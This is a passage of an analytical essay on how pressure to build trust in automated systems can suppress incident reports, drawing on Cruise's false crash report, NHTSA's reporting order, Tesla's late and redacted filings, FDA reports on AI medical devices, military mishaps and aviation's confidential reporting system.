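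Rewards can also discourage reporting. *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace* (1999) looked at safety programs that reward supervisors and employees for reducing injury rates. These programs resemble trust targets, because people can earn the reward by preventing injuries or by not reporting them. Workers also gave up on reporting when managers hadn't responded to earlier reports. Uber ignored a lead operator's list of complaints days before its test car killed Elaine Herzberg, and a company that ignores complaints may receive fewer of them in future.

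Soldiers, like other workers, often don't report injuries. In a US Army study that *Why Workers Hesitate* cites, soldiers didn't report 49% of their injuries to medical staff, mostly because they feared for their careers or wanted to avoid restrictions on their duties. Reporting a software fault wouldn't normally put a soldier on restricted duty, but it might annoy a commander who has promised that the software will be ready.

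None of these studies involved automation, so their percentages don't carry over. Under-reporting could be more common with machines, because injured people usually know they are hurt, while an operator may never notice a wrong classification. It could also be much less common, because a machine can record its own behavior. But someone still has to review the recording and report what it shows. According to Washington State University's page on Probst's research, injuries can go unreported when employees don't tell their employer or when the employer doesn't tell regulators. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had a complete video of its worst accident and still filed a false report on it.

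### What Cruise told regulators

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car didn't detect that she was underneath it. It then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes how Cruise reported the accident to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. In a video call the morning after the accident, Cruise employees summarized it without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but the part with the dragging didn't play because of technical trouble. The written report Cruise filed that afternoon also left out the dragging, although it had to cover events before, during and after the crash. Cruise gave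 NHTSA the full video the same day but didn't correct the report, even in an update ten days after the accident.

The written report left out the dragging, which was more informative than the first collision because that collision was mainly evidence about a human driver. Cruise's software had failed to detect a person under the car and then carried out a maneuver that made her injuries worse. Someone who read only the report would have learned nothing about that fault.

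GM and Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents (Rogerson, 2024, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*). It concluded that Cruise's leaders and employees had not intentionally misled regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, bad coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a basic misunderstanding of Cruise's obligations to them.

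NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). CarPro reports that Cruise also had to submit a plan for complying with the reporting rules. In November, Cruise admitted to a federal charge of providing a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, run a safety compliance program and report on it every year. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement within three years. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports that California's utilities commission separately fined the company $112,500.

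Cruise's fines add up to about $2.1 million. Losing the trust of California's regulators probably cost the company more, since the state suspended its driverless permit. According to Carscoops, Cruise cut 24% of its workforce, and nine senior figures left, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt.

### Confusion or reputation?

There is good evidence that Cruise was badly coordinated. *Cruise's Handling of the October Incident* (Ziniti, 2024) reports that none of the 75 employees in an online crisis channel watched the full video for hours after it became available. Some employees knew about the dragging but didn't tell the colleagues who had to brief regulators. Those colleagues found out "on the fly" while watching the video in a meeting, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise also gave NHTSA the video that afternoon,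 which it probably wouldn't have done if it had been determined to hide the dragging.

But confusion alone should also produce some mistakes that make the company look worse, and Cruise's omissions made it look better. According to Luu's summary of the law firm's report, Cruise's leaders were "fixated on correcting the inaccurate media narrative" that their car had caused the accident, so they told officials about the other car and left out important facts about their own. OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that when internet problems interrupted the video in three meetings, Cruise's employees "remained silent" about what officials probably couldn't see. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that the company kept giving the media and the public incomplete facts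 after the full facts had emerged.

Poor coordination better explains the first few hours, but protecting Cruise's reputation better explains the rest, because by the ten-day update the company had had plenty of time to find out what was in its own video. The official findings don't settle the matter, since the law firm that found no intent to deceive was working for Cruise and GM, and the admission of intent came in a negotiated agreement that spared Cruise a trial.

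Cruise's leaders were right that another driver had caused the first collision, and they may have thought their cars deserved the trust they were defending. That makes the case more worrying, because people can distort a record without believing they have anything to hide. The case is evidence that wanting to protect trust can corrupt incident reports. It doesn't show how much a deadline would add, because nobody has reported that Cruise set a target or a date for public trust.

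### The federal crash-reporting order

Cruise had to file its report under an order that NHTSA issued in 2021. Companies must report certain crashes if an automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The order covers driver assistance systems and automated driving systems, which are designed to do all the driving in some conditions. NHTSA relaxed the rules effective June 16, 2025.

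| | Previous rule | Rule since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital or hits a pedestrian or cyclist | Report in one day, update in ten | Report in five days |
| Driver-assistance crash with a towed car but no air bag deployment or serious harm | Report in five days | No report |
| Minor crash of an automated driving system | Report monthly | Report monthly if damage exceeds $1,000, the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved |
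| New information | Update any important detail | Update listed items, including the description of the crash |

NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) estimates that these reports will take companies 19,208 hours a year, down 39% from 31,319. NHTSA argues that it lost little from the change because it often took several days to follow up on a report anyway, and companies usually called about notable crashes at once. In FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025), its chief counsel says the agency also wanted to help companies "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process."

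The longer deadline seems reasonable, since a report written in a day is more likely to contain mistakes. Under the new rule, Cruise would have had five days to check its facts, but it would not have had to file the ten-day update, which gave it a second chance to mention the dragging. No longer requiring a report when a car is towed loses more information. A driver-assistance crash that wrecks a car but hurts nobody can reveal the same software fault as a fatal one, and such crashes are presumably more common.

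A company has to report only crashes it has "notice" of. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines notice broadly enough to include a news story or a customer's complaint, but a company that collects little data from its cars will still hear of fewer crashes. Consumer Reports (2026) gives the example of Ford, which learned of its fatal San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from federal investigators. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate its system rather than to find crashes. Consumer Reports wants any company that can monitor its cars to be required to find and report their crashes. That would remove a perverse incentive, since a carmaker can now report fewer crashes by not looking for them.

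### Late reports and blacked-out ones

Tesla's cars send back a lot of data, but some of its crash reports arrived "several months or more" after the crash, Claims Journal reported in August 2025. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla that September, lists about 120 reports that may have been late. It requests a history of system outages, which could confirm Tesla's explanation, and information about allegations that customers had told Tesla about crashes that Tesla never reported. The letter does not conclude that Tesla broke the rules, but if it did, Tesla could face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

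Even an unintentional delay makes reports less useful for calibration. Tesla updates its software often, so a report that arrives six months late may describe a version that few drivers still use.

The public also sees much less than NHTSA does. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the description of the crash. According to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla files roughly 85% of the industry's driver-assistance reports and withholds all three items on virtually all of them. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their descriptions. Tesla may have trade secrets to protect, but a driver would need these items to learn when to be careful. With only a count of crashes, she could learn at most how much to trust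 the system on average.

Journalists have started to recover missing details by matching the times and places in the redacted reports to local news stories. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, the most in any month. Four were fatal, and the public hadn't known that Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was involved. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further matches in November. A system may have been in use without causing the crash.

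The order also doesn't cover failures that don't involve a collision. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA told companies to fix a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars getting in the way of emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). An operator doesn't have to file a crash report if its robotaxi blocks an ambulance without touching anything. The order will stay in force until April 2028, and in 2026 NHTSA asked for approval to keep collecting the reports for another three years.

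### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public database of problems with medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions that they learn about. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, and doctors and patients can report problems voluntarily. The FDA warns that the reports often lack detail, sometimes duplicate each other and can't establish what caused an injury.

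Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, shows how hard the database is to interpret. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports about the system in its first three years or so on the market, one of which involved an injury. Its seller, Acclarent, added machine learning in 2021. Since then the FDA has received at least 100 reports, roughly nine times as many per year, describing at least 10 injuries. Most of the injury reports allege that the system misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

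The increase might mean that the AI made the device worse, that more surgeons were using it, or that surgeons had become more willing to report problems. Telling these explanations apart would require the number of operations that used the device each year, which the reports don't include. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that TruDi was in use when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" linking the AI to any injury.

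Both stroke patients have sued. One of them alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in the device "as a marketing tool" and that the company "lowered its safety standards to rush the new technology to market," with a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of it. If she proves this, TruDi will be a clear case of commercial pressure distorting the decision about whether a device was ready. Acclarent denies the allegations, and Reuters couldn't verify them.

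Reuters also searched the database for every device on the FDA's list of products that use AI. It found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025, of which at least 115 (8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Software may have been involved in more of them, because a surgeon who gets a wrong reading may not know whether the software or a sensor produced it.

Manufacturers investigate many of the reports themselves. At least 16 concerned alleged failures of Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors to detect abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic concluded that its device had missed only one, and attributed some of the others to data display problems or "user confusion." Medtronic may be right, but it didn't fully explain each case, and confusion among users can itself result from a design fault.

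Recalls are firmer evidence than reports because someone has confirmed the problem. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of authorization, about twice the rate for all devices authorized under similar rules. Since most AI devices don't have to be tested on patients before they go on sale, early recalls may reflect problems that a trial would have caught. They may also reflect manufacturers watching new products closely. The study can't show how many problems never came to light, because it counts only recalls.

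### Military mishaps

Much less is public about failures of autonomous military systems. There doesn't seem to be an equivalent of NHTSA's monthly data files that counts failures by system and software version. Outsiders learn about individual accidents when a company announces one, as General Atomics did after losing a YFQ-42A, or when someone leaks a video, as happened with the Navy's drone boats.

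The failures that matter most for calibration often cause little injury or damage. The US military ranks mishaps mainly by injuries and the cost of damage, so if an uncrewed jet failed to carry out an order and then landed safely, that might not count as a mishap. Pilots in its unit would presumably talk about it, but pilots elsewhere might never hear of it.

Some of this secrecy is sensible, because information about when the jets ignore orders would also be useful to an enemy. But operators, testers and congressional overseers could see the figures without their being made public. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they do, and no public evidence shows that a trust target has led anyone to suppress a report.

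### When more reports are good news

The number of reports is the number of failures multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose a drone fails 100 times in a year and its operators report 20% of the failures. The manufacturer fixes some faults, and the squadron introduces a simpler reporting form. The next year the drone fails 60 times and operators report 50%. Reports have risen from 20 to 30 even though the drone failed 40% less often. A manager who has promised to build trust by September would probably be dismayed by the increase, and might discourage the reporting that helped engineers fix the drone.

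The same problem affects comparisons between companies. NHTSA warns in *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, its page on the data, that a manufacturer whose cars send back more data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more of them. NHTSA also doesn't collect mileage. Tesla's large share of the reports is therefore weak evidence that its cars are more dangerous, as Lambert acknowledges.

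Severe incidents are harder to overlook, so they provide a partial check on reporting. If reports of minor faults double while serious accidents per flight hour stay level, better reporting is a likelier explanation than more faults. Comparing the reports with a random sample of the machine's own recordings would be a better check.

Civil aviation has long tried to make it safer for people to report incidents. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the crew who died.

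Less than two years later, the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and hazards. NASA runs the system instead of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so reports go to an agency that can't punish anyone. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA also generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.

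Cruise's employees faced nearly the opposite incentives. They were reporting an accident already in the news to an agency with power over their company, and their leaders were preoccupied with the coverage. A confidential system wouldn't have replaced Cruise's duty to report the crash, but it might have given an employee who knew about the dragging another way to report it.

Voluntary reports can't measure how often something goes wrong, because nobody knows how many people stayed silent. They are better at revealing kinds of failure that nobody had thought to count. A program for uncrewed jets could use automatic recordings to measure failure rates and confidential reports to find unexpected problems. Confidentiality would be harder to provide than in civil aviation, where thousands of crews fly airliners. When only a handful of pilots have flown a new jet, a commander can probably guess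 who wrote a report from the date and the maneuver.
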